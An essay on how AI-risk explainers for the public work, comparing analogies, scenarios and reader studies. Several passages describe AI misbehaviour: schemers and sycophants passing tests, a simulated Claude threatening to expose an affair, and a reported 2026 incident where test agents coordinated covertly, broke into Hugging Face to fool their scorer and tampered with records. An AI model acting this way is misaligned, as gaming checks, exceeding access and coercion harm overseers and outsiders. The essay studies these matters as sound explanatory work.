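He starts with a machine whose only goal is to cure cancer, and which notices that nuclear war would leave nobody with cancer. Someone proposes adding a rule against killing people. The machine still prefers the war, so it has a reason to reprogram itself without the rule. If the programmers forbid that, it can build a copy of itself that lacks the rule. If they forbid the copy too, it can look for loopholes, such as releasing a virus and arguing that the virus did the killing. If the machine is instead told to cure cancer in the way its programmer wants, it has a reason to change what the programmer wants.

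After three or four rounds, a reader can predict the next failure, which teaches them more than any single answer would. A rule that conflicts with a machine's goal is an obstacle to that goal, and a very clever machine will be good at getting round obstacles. But every round assumes that the machine pursues one goal with no sense of proportion. A reader who doubts this will find the fifth question rather repetitive, because it refutes another fix for a machine they don't expect anyone to build.

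The comments show which objections Alexander left out. One reader asked for a seventh question, on why very smart people in high places say there is no problem. Another, who had come from a longer introduction, *AGI Safety from First Principles*, pointed out that the FAQ hardly touches on agency, meaning whether a system pursues aims of its own. *AGI Safety from First Principles* argues that training has to select for agency, which does not simply appear once a system is intelligent enough. The omission is serious because many of the specialists in Field's survey also doubted that future AIs would have drives of their own.

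Urban lists the doubts he had before he began his research, including why a robot would "want" anything in the first place. He eventually answers that its programmers gave it a goal.

### Where a bad goal comes from

The explainers all try to persuade the reader that a capable system could pursue something terrible even though its makers meant well. The older and newer ones differ most in how they explain this, and Urban's answer is typical of its time.

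Urban supplies the missing steps with a story. A company called Robotica builds Turry, a machine that writes notes by hand. Turry learns by writing "We love our customers", photographing the note, comparing it with thousands of samples of real handwriting, and getting a rating of GOOD or BAD. Its programmed goal is to write and test as many notes as it can, as fast as it can, and to keep improving. Turry becomes superintelligent, kills everyone, and covers the Earth in stacks of notes. Urban explains that an AI's motivation is whatever we programmed it to be, and that Turry kept its original goal throughout, without malfunctioning or turning evil.

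Alexander explains that people balance thousands of considerations without noticing, while the machine told to cure cancer has perhaps three: leaving as little cancer as possible, finishing quickly, and being sure of success. Launching the missiles does well on all of them. Alexander says a superintelligence would know that nobody meant this, but the command did not mention what people would like. He compares this to people using condoms even though they understand that evolution gave them a sex drive so that they would reproduce.

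In both versions, people chose the goal. Robotica wanted notes and the programmers wanted cancer gone, but neither foresaw what a superintelligence would do to achieve that. A newcomer can reasonably conclude that the remedy is to write the goal more carefully.

In their second chapter, "Grown, Not Crafted", Yudkowsky and Soares argue instead that engineers never write the goal. Training rewards behaviour, and the system ends up with whatever drives happened to produce that behaviour, which may not be the ones its makers intended. Among other comparisons, they note that evolution favoured people who liked high-energy food, but those people's descendants invented sweeteners with almost no energy.

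Turry's story already contains this version, though Urban doesn't use it. The GOOD and BAD ratings are a simple form of training, and as with the system rewarded for helpful answers, the engineers could not tell from the notes whether Turry wanted to write well or to get high ratings. Urban also gives Turry a programmed goal, which makes the story easier to follow but removes the step that a newcomer now needs. Alexander's contraception example also fits the newer account better than his own, because evolution selected for reproduction without ever commanding it, and produced creatures who want other things.

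Chatbots have made the older version harder to believe, which neither writer could easily have foreseen. Anyone who has used one knows that it can tell curing cancer from killing cancer patients. A commenter on the FAQ argues more technically that the two phrases should lie far apart in a map of meanings, so a designer could reduce the machine's reward as its actions got further from the goal it was given. Another commenter explains that the early warnings were based on the assumption that engineers would build intelligence purely by reinforcement learning (training by reward), without letting the system learn language first. The same commenter thinks the warnings still apply wherever developers use that method. Alexander's own reply is that knowing what people want is different from wanting it, but a reader who comes to the missile example first may stop reading before reaching that reply.

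To follow the newer version, readers must accept the first two of the seven steps, that developers train AI systems and that they cannot look up those systems' goals. Urban and Alexander could mostly leave these steps out. The newer version also has a weaker conclusion, because an unknown goal might be harmless. Still, it's the better explanation for someone starting now, because it describes how companies make these systems and doesn't depend on a machine misreading a sentence.

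### What newer introductions no longer have to argue

The earlier writers spent much of their effort arguing that machines could do the intellectual work people do, a claim that now needs much less defence. All of Urban's first part builds up to this claim. In the second, he cites a survey in which the median expert gave even odds of human-level AI by 2040, then adds about 20 years for the step to superintelligence, which gives 2060. Alexander opens his second question with the objection that AIs are not as smart as rats, and concedes that no AI can pass a first-grade reading comprehension test. A few lines later, an editor has added that GPT-4 can write computer programs and poetry and scores better than 89% of people on the bar exam.

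On this point, Alexander writes mostly about speed. He imagines a scale of intelligence on which the average person scores 100 and Einstein scores 200, with computers gaining two points a year. Computers would take fifty years to get from the average person to Einstein, which is plenty of time to prepare. But evolution took about fifty million years to get from the first rat-like creatures to chimpanzees and only about five million to get from there to humans, so perhaps the average person belongs at 98 and Einstein at 100. At two points a year, computers would then cross the gap in one year. Nobody knows how wide the gap really is, but the exercise shows a newcomer that expecting fifty years of warning means assuming it is wide.

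He also imagines an AI that works on improving AI. It makes a breakthrough after nine days, and each breakthrough makes it 10% faster. The total time for any number of breakthroughs, in days, can never exceed

9 + 9/1.1 + 9/1.1² + 9/1.1³ + … = 9 × 11 = 99

so the AI that starts on 1 January has run through infinitely many breakthroughs by about 10 April. (Alexander has it making one every second by 29 March, which is a little early.) Obviously something would stop it before then, and he says that it would run into physical limits. The calculation also assumes that the hundredth breakthrough is no harder to find than the first. If each were 10% harder than the last, the extra difficulty would cancel the extra speed, and they would go on arriving every nine days.

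An introduction written in 2026 can open with something AI has already done, without asking the reader to imagine a time traveller. *The case for AI safety* (2026), a post on a personal blog, opens in May of that year with mathematicians in shock because an OpenAI model has solved a geometry problem that nobody had made progress on since 1946. This is only one blog, and others may open differently, but it would be odd now to spend ten thousand words persuading people that computers might become good at thinking.

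The older texts also argue at length about keeping an AI isolated. In Urban's story, every AI company has a rule against connecting a self-learning system to the internet, and the disaster starts when Robotica breaks it for an hour. Alexander imagines a superintelligence in an airtight chamber deep in a cave, where only trained experts may talk to it. He argues that it would be useless there, and that some less careful team would soon build another. Companies have since routinely connected their systems to the internet because customers want to use them, so readers no longer need a clever argument to believe that someone would.

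Other steps have become harder to explain. In 2015, most readers had no particular view of how an intelligent machine would behave, but now many talk to one every day and find it polite. When Urban writes that a superintelligent Siri would shed its human-like qualities and become an emotionless, alien bot, a reader may reasonably ask why, and Urban offers little explanation beyond saying that the qualities were never real. In Acton's terms, writers now often have to displace an existing belief rather than add a new one.

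Explainers go out of date for these reasons, but people keep recommending them. The LessWrong user Raemon called Alexander's FAQ his go-to explanation of the basics. When asked in 2023 whether it still was, he said yes, for laymen, though he wished there were a more up-to-date one. He said much of its appeal was Alexander's prose, which he would feel awkward copying and altering, and that writing something as good from scratch takes a lot of skill.

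One sceptic in the same discussion argued that nobody had written a good new case because the case is weak. That doesn't follow, because plenty of people had written new introductions and Raemon preferred this one. The sceptic's stronger complaint is that those introductions repeat the same points. Someone who is still unconvinced after reading a FAQ has specific objections, and a newer FAQ would have to answer them. AISafety.info can do this more easily than a text with one author, because an editor can replace one answer or add a question without rewriting the rest.

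### Words the reader doesn't have

In 2016 Alexander asked readers of his blog, Slate Star Codex, to read one of several essays on AI risk, with the authors' names removed, and say how worried they were. The scores differed little between essays (*AI Persuasion Experiment Results*, 2016). The readers' comments are at least as useful to a writer as the scores.

Many readers disliked Lyle Cantor's essay *Russell, Bostrom, and the Risk of AI*, particularly a sentence saying that the computer scientist Steve Omohundro "uses von Neumann's mathematical theory of microeconomics to analyze the likely convergent behavior" of intelligent machines. A mathematician said that even he hated it. Another reader, Deiseach, wrote down what she made of each phrase. She had heard of von Neumann but didn't know who Omohundro was, and she wondered what economics had to do with it. She thought she understood "convergent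 behavior" but suspected that it had a technical meaning she was missing. She worked out roughly what the sentence was about, partly by guessing, but she still didn't know what the machines would do.

Alexander's FAQ covers the same work by Omohundro but leaves out the microeconomic theory, which a newcomer doesn't need. It says that whatever your goal is, you are less likely to achieve it if you are dead.

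Readers still need a few technical terms to look things up and follow the rest of the debate. A writer should define each term right after introducing it, briefly and without other unfamiliar terms, and then keep using it instead of switching to synonyms. It often helps to explain the idea before naming it. Urban first explains that people with a distant goal aim for smaller ones along the way, like stepping stones, and then says that these are called instrumental goals. He is less careful with his abbreviations. ANI, AGI and ASI (artificial narrow, general and super intelligence) differ by a single letter, so readers who forget one have to go back and find it.

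Simple definitions can also be wrong. Urban defines narrow AI as machine intelligence that equals or exceeds humans at a specific thing. In his corrections to the essay, Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, noted that many narrow systems were still worse than people at their own task, such as computers that played Go. He added that these would soon catch up, and they did the following year. The error does little harm to Urban's argument, but a newcomer who knows a bit about computers might notice it and start to wonder about the rest.

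Jargon is hardest to notice when it consists of ordinary words. One forum commenter expected that the average person would not understand "output", a word that most people who write about AI would never think of as technical.

### Shorter is not the same as simpler

That comment was about *The Best Lay Argument is not a Simple English Yud Essay* (2024), a critique of attempts to explain AI risk to the public ("Yud" is Yudkowsky). It argues that people often shorten an argument and simplify its wording without asking which ideas a newcomer needs, and it identifies three ways this goes wrong.

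An introduction can use familiar words and still lose newcomers if it leaves the concepts as they were. One writer's example is a four-step summary of the black-box argument, from AI Impacts' list of ten arguments. The second step packs in so much that a newcomer would understand each word but not the sentence, so it can only remind people of an idea they already have. The writer's replacement begins with the familiar fact that people have mostly made technology by understanding how it works. It then explains that a computer now learns to produce certain outputs without anyone telling it how, so nobody is quite sure why it behaves as it does. For comparison, the writer also asked Claude for a version, and Claude wrote that developers repeatedly tweak random systems until they do what we want. A commenter who had objected to the word "output" preferred Claude's version, with good reason. "Do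 what we want" needs no explanation, and "tweak" describes what the developers are doing.

Both versions are longer than a slogan but much shorter than the supermarket example in the previous section. They still leave a gap between the third step and the fourth. Most unexpected behaviour is merely annoying, and neither version explains why it could be catastrophic in a powerful system.

Another mistake is to keep the wrong detail. A friend of the writer made a poster for the campaign group PauseAI to show the difference between narrow AI and AGI. The writer's partner saw it and thought that an AGI was an AI that makes a chess AI. An AGI could do that, so the poster was not exactly false. But what matters about AGI is that it can do many different tasks, and the poster showed only one. The writer drew a new version in which narrow AI does a single task and AGI does a broad range.

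Finally, the writer complains that some summaries no longer sound like a person. The example again comes from AI Impacts, which writes in its argument about a second species that an orangutan uses a stick to "control juice" while humans control the orangutan. The sentence is baffling to people outside the small circle that uses "control" this way. AI Impacts also mentions the stick, which doesn't matter, before asking whether orangutans should have felt safe inventing humans. The writer would use chimpanzees, say outright that humans dominate them because of superior intelligence, and ask whether chimpanzees are better off for having a more intelligent species around.

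One commenter preferred the original question as more direct, because it makes the reader think of people inventing something more powerful than themselves. Another expected many readers to object that orangutans cannot invent humans. Both are probably right about some readers. The revised question is easier to answer, but it leaves out inventing, which was the connection to AI.

The writer acknowledges having no test results to support any of this, only instinct and conversations with people outside the field. A drama teacher who read the post guessed that ten of the hundred or so people he regularly meets would understand the new versions if they spent twenty seconds on them. The critique's writer found this plausible and expected those ten to be more influential than most. Reaching them may be enough for some purposes, but they are a much smaller audience than the word "layperson" suggests.

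The writer suggests checking a draft by imagining a reader who has understood it, and asking what that reader would have to say in a summary to show it. This helps in deciding what the main point is. It is less good for finding out whether the text makes that point, because the imaginary reader knows whatever the person drafting knows, which is the curse of knowledge again. The partner who misread the poster was more help, and that check took one real person and probably less than a minute.

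### Telling readers what they think

Every explainer has to anticipate objections, so it will sometimes answer one the reader never had. The clearest example is in the comments under Alexander's experiment.

Cantor's essay describes a machine that turns the world into paperclips. He concedes that this may seem silly. He supposes the reader expects that a machine clever enough to take over the world would see that turning it into paperclips is a waste, and asks, "But why do you think that?"

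A reader called Rebecca Friedman stopped there. "I'm not five years old; of course I don't think that," she recalled thinking. She had grown up on science fiction and took it for granted that an alien mind would not think like a human one. She understood that Cantor probably included the objection because many people raise it, and that he did not mean to insult anyone, but it still felt patronising. She had plenty of other things to read by writers who did not misjudge her. She had also disliked the academic style and the reliance on important people's opinions, so this was not her only reason for stopping.

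Cantor replied that he saw the orthogonality thesis as the main obstacle to persuading people. He had assumed that the vast majority of readers would think an AI could not have a stupid goal, and had followed a formula of stating each claim, then raising and answering the most common objection. He accepted that his assumption might have put off readers like her, though it might also have made the essay more persuasive to people who held the objection. But he agreed that telling people what they are thinking seems rude, and called it a habit probably worth breaking.

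He was quite possibly right about most newcomers, but Friedman and the other readers of Slate Star Codex were not typical newcomers. Only about 2% of the readers had never heard of the debate over AI risk, and 60% said they knew it at least fairly well. Cantor's paragraph supplies the missing step where it is needed for someone who believes that cleverness brings wisdom, so Friedman's complaint is a poor reason to remove the objection.

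It is a good reason to change the wording. If Cantor had written that many people expect the machine to know better, readers who expected this would have recognised themselves, and Friedman could have agreed that those people were mistaken. A FAQ does this automatically. In his question 4.1, Alexander deals with a very similar objection, that a superintelligence would be smart enough to avoid silly mistakes. The question belongs to an imaginary sceptic, so readers who don't share it can move on. Several readers said they liked his format because it addressed the concerns newcomers might raise.

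Urban gets a similar effect in a continuous essay by attributing the objections to himself. He says he used to find films about evil robots unrealistic and wonder why we couldn't just cut off the power. When he tells readers he knows what their attitude is, he adds that he shared it until he began his research. But he does not always include himself in this way. Straight after the story of Turry, he tells readers that the experts' greatest fear is that "you're not scared", and a reader who is already scared by then might feel much as Friedman did.

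Telling readers what they wrongly believe can hint that they are several steps behind, which is the kind of condescension Yudkowsky warned about. Acton's advice to ask first is hard to follow in print. Miles came close by starting from questions viewers had asked in video comments, though those viewers had at least stayed long enough to write something. Friedman had stopped reading, and Cantor heard from her only because he asked what was wrong with his essay after another reader called it terrible.

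## Which analogies, scenarios and real incidents help, and how do they mislead?

A writer who can't ask readers what they believe can still assume that most of them know what a job interview is, or why people use contraception. An analogy uses that knowledge, so the writer only has to explain how the familiar case corresponds to the new one. For example, a child who has to hire a manager can't easily tell an honest applicant from a good liar. If a company training an AI system is in the child's position, the reader can understand the company's problem without first learning how training works.

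But an analogy that closes an inferential gap can also introduce a disputed premise, because readers carry over other facts about the familiar case. Job applicants, for example, have aims of their own before anyone interviews them. A reader who thinks of AI systems as applicants will probably assume the same about the systems, though the writer never argued for this and it may be false.

Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, collected 55 analogies for AI in *AI is Like…*, a 2023 Institute for Law & AI review. He grouped them by whether they concern what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, what they use it for, or what side effects it has. The review is about law and policy, but Maas gives inferential distance as one reason such analogies help the public and policymakers. He also warns that picking one analogy hides the alternatives, that an analogy can leave out an important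 feature or suggest one that doesn't exist, and that it can stop people from understanding a technology on its own terms.

His example from copyright law shows how a comparison can assume the very point in dispute. People suing the makers of image generators called the programs sophisticated collage tools that keep compressed copies of their training images. Others answered that the programs keep no such copies and are more like an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a picture. Anyone who accepts the collage comparison has more or less accepted that copying took place.

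A metaphor's influence has limits. Maas describes a 2011 study in which people who read about crime as a "beast" recommended law-and-order policies, while people who read about it as a "virus" put more weight on public-health measures. Most of the "virus" group still favoured law and order, but by a smaller majority.

Newcomers also have their own metaphors for AI. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected some from the public, including an assistant that needs oversight, a friend who knows everything, a fairy godmother and a wolf in sheep's clothing. Someone who thinks of AI as an assistant already imagines a boss in charge of it, and an explainer's analogy has to compete with that picture.

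### Paperclips

*Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, describes the paperclip maximiser, a superintelligence whose top goal is to make paperclips. It turns first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories. The story illustrates orthogonality, because the machine's intelligence gives it no reason to find paperclips pointless. It also illustrates instrumental convergence, because even a machine whose only goal is paperclips has reason to acquire metal and energy and to remove people who might change that goal. The dull goal also makes the machine harder to mistake for a film villain.

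The story doesn't say where the goal came from. Most readers assume somebody at a factory typed it in, which is the older picture of AI that Urban and Alexander relied on. According to the LessWrong wiki, Yudkowsky meant something different. In his version, the makers try to give the machine another goal, but it ends up with one that looks arbitrary to people, such as making tiny shapes that happen to resemble paperclips. The wiki now calls this a "squiggle maximizer" to prevent the misreading. This version fits the newer account of where a bad goal comes from, and it needs the same earlier steps.

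Steven Pinker, a psychologist, objects in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) that the machine would have to be both brilliant enough to overpower humanity and stupid enough to misunderstand a simple request. The usual answer is that it understands the request and doesn't care. That answer is fair, but the story was supposed to make this clear, and Pinker had already heard it. Rebecca Friedman, the reader who gave up on Cantor's essay, needed no persuading on this point. The story may therefore work best on people who already accept the point it is meant to teach.

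### Contraception

Alexander's comparison with contraception better explains where a bad goal could come from. People who use contraception keep the sex drive that evolution gave them but avoid having children. The comparison supports the second step, about hidden goals, because for a very long time a creature that wanted sex behaved so much like one that wanted descendants that an observer could not have told them apart. It also somewhat supports the orthogonality thesis, since people eventually worked out what evolution had selected them for and mostly didn't change their plans.

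The great advantage of the evolution analogy over the paperclip scenario is that it describes something that happened. But writers who use it tend to say that evolution "wanted" people to reproduce, and a newcomer may then imagine a designer who tried hard and failed. Evolution had no intentions and ran no tests. It could not notice in early humans that a desire no longer served reproduction, and then correct it. Developers can at least try to do this.

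The technical objection is more serious. In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, the AI researcher Quintin Pope argues that evolution shaped people's goals only indirectly, through how they learn and what their brains find rewarding. Each person then acquired goals through experience. Training adjusts the model itself, so Pope thinks it is more like one person's learning over a lifetime than like evolution. That comparison is much more reassuring, because what people come to want usually depends heavily on what has rewarded them.

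Jacob Cannell's *Evolution Solved Alignment* (2023) argues that evolution has done extremely well by its own standard, since there are now billions of humans. A defender of the analogy between evolution and AI training can answer that contraception is recent and that birth rates in many countries have since fallen below replacement. Neither side can settle much this way, because there is only one example of evolution producing a species as clever as ours. The analogy is good evidence that selecting for a result can produce a creature with other aims, but it provides very little evidence about how often training will do so.

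### Growing and building

"Grown, not built", a variant of Yudkowsky and Soares's chapter title, is the shortest of the common analogies. It supports the first step, about training. A gardener chooses the seed and the soil but doesn't design the leaves. The analogy is probably the quickest way to correct someone who thinks a chatbot follows a script.

Describing AI as grown also suggests things that training does not involve. A seed already contains a plan for the plant, whereas a model starts as random numbers. Living things generally try to stay alive, so a reader may accept, without hearing the argument for it, that AI would resist being switched off. The reader has then agreed to the fifth step for a bad reason, and will drop it as soon as someone points out that a model isn't alive.

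"Grown" can also make developers sound more helpless than they are. People have bred wheat and dogs to suit themselves for thousands of years. In *AI Is Easy to Control* (2023), Nora Belrose and Pope note that developers can see and change anything inside a model, which nobody can do with a brain. This access is a real advantage that the word "grown" hides, although being able to read a model's numbers is not the same as understanding them.

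Some researchers would start from a different comparison. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a proposal to think of large models as cultural technologies, which make human knowledge available like a library and reorganise it like a market or a bureaucracy. It is hard to imagine a library resisting the people who run it, so readers who start with this comparison will find the later steps of the argument strange. Readers who start by comparing models to organisms will find the same steps natural, and both groups will have formed these impressions before hearing any evidence.

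### A child with a company to run

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, offers a more elaborate analogy in *Why AI Alignment Could Be Hard With Modern Deep Learning* (2021). An eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and has no trusted adult to turn to. The child must hire an adult to run the company and look after the money, choosing from many applicants through interviews or work trials the child designs, without references. Cotra sorts the applicants into saints, who want to help; sycophants, who will do whatever pleases the child now, regardless of what happens later; and schemers, who want the company for themselves. All three types have reason to do well in the trial.

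Of the four analogies, this one explains best why testing may not be enough. Good answers are exactly what the child would get from all three kinds of applicant, and an applicant who knows more than the child can work out which answers the child hopes for. The sycophant is particularly useful. Newcomers tend to think of either an obedient machine or a rebellious one, and few would think of a machine that earns high ratings by telling people what they like to hear. The story needs no biology and hardly any science fiction. (At least one person, Wilson, has pilot-tested a text based on it.)

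The analogy's weak point is that the applicants arrive with their motives already formed, while training is supposed to form a model's motives. A closer match would be a child who could adjust an applicant's brain slightly after every answer, millions of times, until the answers were good. It is much less obvious that this child would end up with a schemer. That could happen if scheming were an easy way for a brain to produce good answers, but the story gives no reason to think it is.

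Belrose and Pope criticize this kind of reasoning in *Counting Arguments Provide No Evidence for AI Doom* (2024). They say that even if many possible schemers would pass the test, it doesn't follow that training will probably produce one. By the same logic, a trained network should nearly always fail on new examples, because most of the possible networks that fit the training examples would fail on new ones. Yet trained networks often do well on new examples. This is a good reply to anyone who treats the pool of applicants in Cotra's story as a set of odds, but the story can still illustrate what a test can't rule out.

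The child's age is a premise too, because a reader who accepts that people are like an eight-year-old compared with AI has already accepted the third step, that AI will come to exceed humans. Developers also have options the child lacks, such as testing the same applicant in thousands of different trials or using one AI system to check another.

### Does it matter if a writer says that AI "thinks"?

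All these comparisons make it easy to describe machines as wanting, knowing and deciding. Many scholars think this language misleads people. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* cites Mitchell's complaint that phrases like "AI thinks" and "alien intelligence" can mislead even scientists. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) argues that metaphors now shape how the public understands AI and are hard to remove once established.

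Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether describing AI in human terms changes how people see it. The 815 participants were Americans recruited online who had passed a reading test and had neither a computer science degree nor a course on AI. They answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages of articles, either about language models or about the systems that recommend films and products. The researchers wrote two versions of each packet. For example, people assigned to language models read either that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do" or that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them."

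The researchers compared the two versions on 13 outcomes, including who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether people could lose control of it, and whether it will replace doctors and teachers. They used Bayes factors, which measure how many times better the data fit one hypothesis than another. A factor above 3 counts as moderate evidence, and anything between 1/3 and 3 is inconclusive. With the two technologies combined, 12 of the 13 comparisons favoured no difference between the wordings, and the other was inconclusive.

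Writers probably don't need to worry, then, that an occasional "thinks" will immediately change a reader's opinions. The same can't be assumed to hold for analogies, because the study changed verbs and sentence structure but kept the content the same, and an analogy changes the content. Hou and colleagues also point out that small effects could build up over years of exposure, which is closer to what the critics fear.

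A fifth group of 97 people read a packet the researchers called "Doomsday". It contained excerpts from a Center for AI Safety overview of catastrophic risks, a newspaper article about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google to warn of the danger, and Anthropic's account of simulations in which AI models turned against a company. Afterwards, these readers rated AI's effect on society 0.40 points lower on a five-point scale (Bayes factor about 147,000), and their confidence in safety testing fell by 0.32 points (Bayes factor 37).

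The researchers only compared this group's answers before and after reading, so part of the change could be a demand effect, in which people give the answers they think the researcher wants. But the other groups provide a rough check. Their ratings of AI's effect on society rose slightly, by 0.05 to 0.13 points, and so did their confidence in testing. The packet therefore seems to have changed people's views, although it is unclear whether the statistics, the famous scientist or the simulations did it.

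The result on losing control of AI was inconclusive. Agreement fell by 0.14 points among the Doomsday readers, but the questions before and after reading were different. Before reading, people said whether AI might become harder to override. Afterwards, they said whether humans might no longer be able to turn it off, which is a stronger claim. Agreement also fell in the other four groups, by 0.29 to 0.75 points. The smaller fall among Doomsday readers might mean that the packet made them more worried about control, but the study did not test that comparison.

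### Stories with dates

None of the four analogies includes a rival company, so they can't explain why people who saw the danger would carry on, but a scenario can. The best known is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published in April 2025 with Scott Alexander and three others. It follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, roughly month by month. OpenBrain uses its AI systems to speed up its own research, and a Chinese competitor is close behind. In 2027 the company finds ambiguous evidence that its newest system is pursuing its own aims, but stopping would mean giving up the lead. In one of the two endings, the company carries on and the machines eventually kill nearly everyone, and in the other it slows down and people survive.

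A detailed scenario answers "why wouldn't they just switch it off?" much more fully than a sentence about instrumental goals, because the reader can see who would have to make the decision, what they would know, and what they would lose. Dates make a scenario easier to picture. The claim that "AI could speed up AI research" is easy to agree with and forget, but readers can imagine a company doing a year's research in a few weeks during a particular summer. Dates also give readers specific developments to look out for, so they can check the story as time passes.

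The standard objection to detailed scenarios is that adding detail makes a story feel more likely but actually makes it less likely. An event can never be less probable than the same event plus something else. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed how easily people forget this in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). They asked some professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983, and asked others how likely it was that there would be both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a break in relations. The second group gave the higher probability, presumably because the invasion supplied a reason for the break.

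A scenario supplies such reasons throughout, but as with a long argument, each added step makes the whole less likely. A story with twenty events, each 90% likely given the ones before, has only about a 12% chance of happening in full. A reader who finds every event believable may come away thinking the ending is believable too.

That is a good objection to believing this particular story, but a weaker one to worrying about the outcome, which could come about in many other ways. The title also causes confusion. The authors have said that 2027 was the single year they thought most likely, but that their median estimates were somewhat later. These views are consistent, because someone can think 2027 more likely than any other year and still think a later date is more likely than not. But a newcomer who sees only the title will take it as a prediction, and may decide that the whole argument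 has failed if 2027 passes quietly.

Detail can also make people believe a story less. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when people help write a scenario about their own lives. Participants answer questions about their circumstances, and a program writes the start of a story in which an event disrupts their life, then suggests phrases as they continue it for six or seven minutes. The two experiments concerned cuts to science funding (1,007 people) and a cyberattack on satellites (894 people), not AI risk. The researchers randomly assigned participants to write such a story, read an expert's story on the same general topic, or use the program to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

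The personal stories made both risks feel closer. Compared with the expert's story, the difference was 0.36 standard deviations for science funding and 0.38 for satellites, and compared with unrelated writing it was 0.80 and 0.90. Opinions about policy changed less dependably:

| Effect on policy attitudes, in standard deviations | Science funding | Satellite attack |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with reading an expert's story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
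| Compared with unrelated writing | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect that people already had firmer views about science funding. In that experiment, attitudes changed among people who knew little about the topic but hardly changed among the rest. This is mildly encouraging for anyone writing for newcomers, although many newcomers to AI risk already have opinions about AI. The researchers also measured the effects right after the task, so the effects may not have lasted.

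The participants' comments are the most useful part for scenario writers. In the science-funding story, each participant faced a 14-month wait for a specialist. Many said this detail made the problem real to them, and many others said they couldn't believe it. In the satellite experiment, 29 of the 78 substantive complaints were about implausibility, and one participant found the story "a bit too doomsday to be believable." Yet opinions moved more in that experiment, so readers can evidently doubt part of a story and still respond to it.

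Another complaint about the satellite stories, 17% of the total, was that they described the disruption without explaining how an attack caused it or what policy could prevent it. A vivid story about life after an AI disaster would have the same fault. It might make people feel that the danger was close while leaving out the steps they needed to judge whether it was real.

### Things that have happened

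A sceptic can dismiss a thought experiment by denying that anything like it could happen. Researchers have tried to answer this objection with simulations like those in the Doomsday packet, where Anthropic's Claude threatened to reveal an executive's affair. But Anthropic had designed the situation to test the model's limits, so a reader can still object that the researchers arranged it.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the fullest outside account. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined the incident with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI meant to keep the agents separate from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages.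 Some had tasks that a mistake in the test had made impossible, and they looked for ways to cheat. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test was scored so that they could fool the scoring program.

This incident is most useful for teaching the fourth step, the orthogonality thesis. Many newcomers share Pinker's feeling that a machine clever enough to be dangerous would understand what people meant. According to METR, the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but joined anyway. At least one other agent refused, and *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, the LessWrong post of the findings, includes its reasoning, in which it called the activity malicious. So understanding the rules did not reliably determine what the agents did, and explainers can now use a real example to show this.

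The incident also illustrates half of instrumental convergence. The agents had many different tasks, but hundreds of them sought the same things, including access to other computers and information about the scoring. The incident points against the other half, which is that agents will try to stay switched on. Some agents agreed to experiments that risked failing their own task, or ended their own run, so that the others could learn from the result. This makes the incident a bad example for explaining that machines will fight for survival.

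The incident gives mixed evidence for the second step. OpenAI did not ask for any of this behaviour, which fits the claim that developers don't know what aims their systems have. But the investigators learned a great deal about the agents' motives from the agents' written reasoning, so the aims were not completely hidden. METR did not study how the behaviour arose during training, so the incident can't show that training gave the agents a lasting goal that nobody intended.

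The incident also doesn't show that people couldn't stop the agents. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July. The investigation did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, or a further break-in to OpenAI's own systems that continued after that date. One commenter asked why OpenAI had not run the test on a machine with no internet connection. That is very close to the neighbour's question about the off switch, and it is a good question in this case.

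The largest gap is between cheating on a test and taking over the world. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, notes that the agents only rarely seemed to want to deceive humans, as opposed to the scoring program. METR did not examine whether they would have done anything more harmful in other circumstances. Cotra, one of the investigators, still regards the incident as a major warning. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), she writes that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, it feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover." She presents this as a personal view, and it depends on expecting the next jump in scale and deceptiveness to be as big as the last. A newcomer can accept every fact in the report without sharing that expectation.

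Explainers who use recent events also need to be ready to correct what they said. Cotra began the investigation believing that the agents wanted to steal the answers to their test, but they had already found a way to work out the answers and were worried about being caught by the scoring program. Someone teaching the incident from the early reports could easily have got the motive wrong. The later account is also limited because the investigators spent six days at OpenAI, relied heavily on AI to read the records, and worked within a scope that OpenAI had agreed. A LessWrong commenter criticised OpenAI for those terms.

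One reader who commented on Cotra's post found the agents' tampering with their own records more threatening than "the old paperclip example" because it suggested that the agents were aware of being watched. Another doubted that "rogue agency" was the right description and suggested that perhaps the system was simply trying very hard to finish its task, and that communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator were useful ways to do that. The reader meant this as a less dramatic explanation, but it describes instrumental convergence fairly well.

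## What do talks, videos and live conversation add?

Talks and videos reach people who would never read a 23,000-word essay, but they make it harder to recover from getting lost. Readers can go back a page or look up a word. Someone at a talk hears each sentence once, at the speaker's pace, and if they miss an early step, they usually miss whatever depends on it. Viewers can pause and replay a video, but they have to notice that they missed something. A conversation reaches far fewer people, but it lets the explainer find out which step the other person is missing.

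### Six minutes or thirty-five

Yudkowsky gave a six-minute TED talk in 2023, at short notice and without slides. In 2025, 80,000 Hours, a career-advice non-profit, released *We're Not Ready for Superintelligence*, a film that retells the *AI 2027* scenario. 80,000 Hours says in *The AI 2027 scenario and what it means* (2025) that it wants the broader public to join the conversation about fast AI progress. It later played the film's full soundtrack, which is about 35 minutes long, on its podcast.

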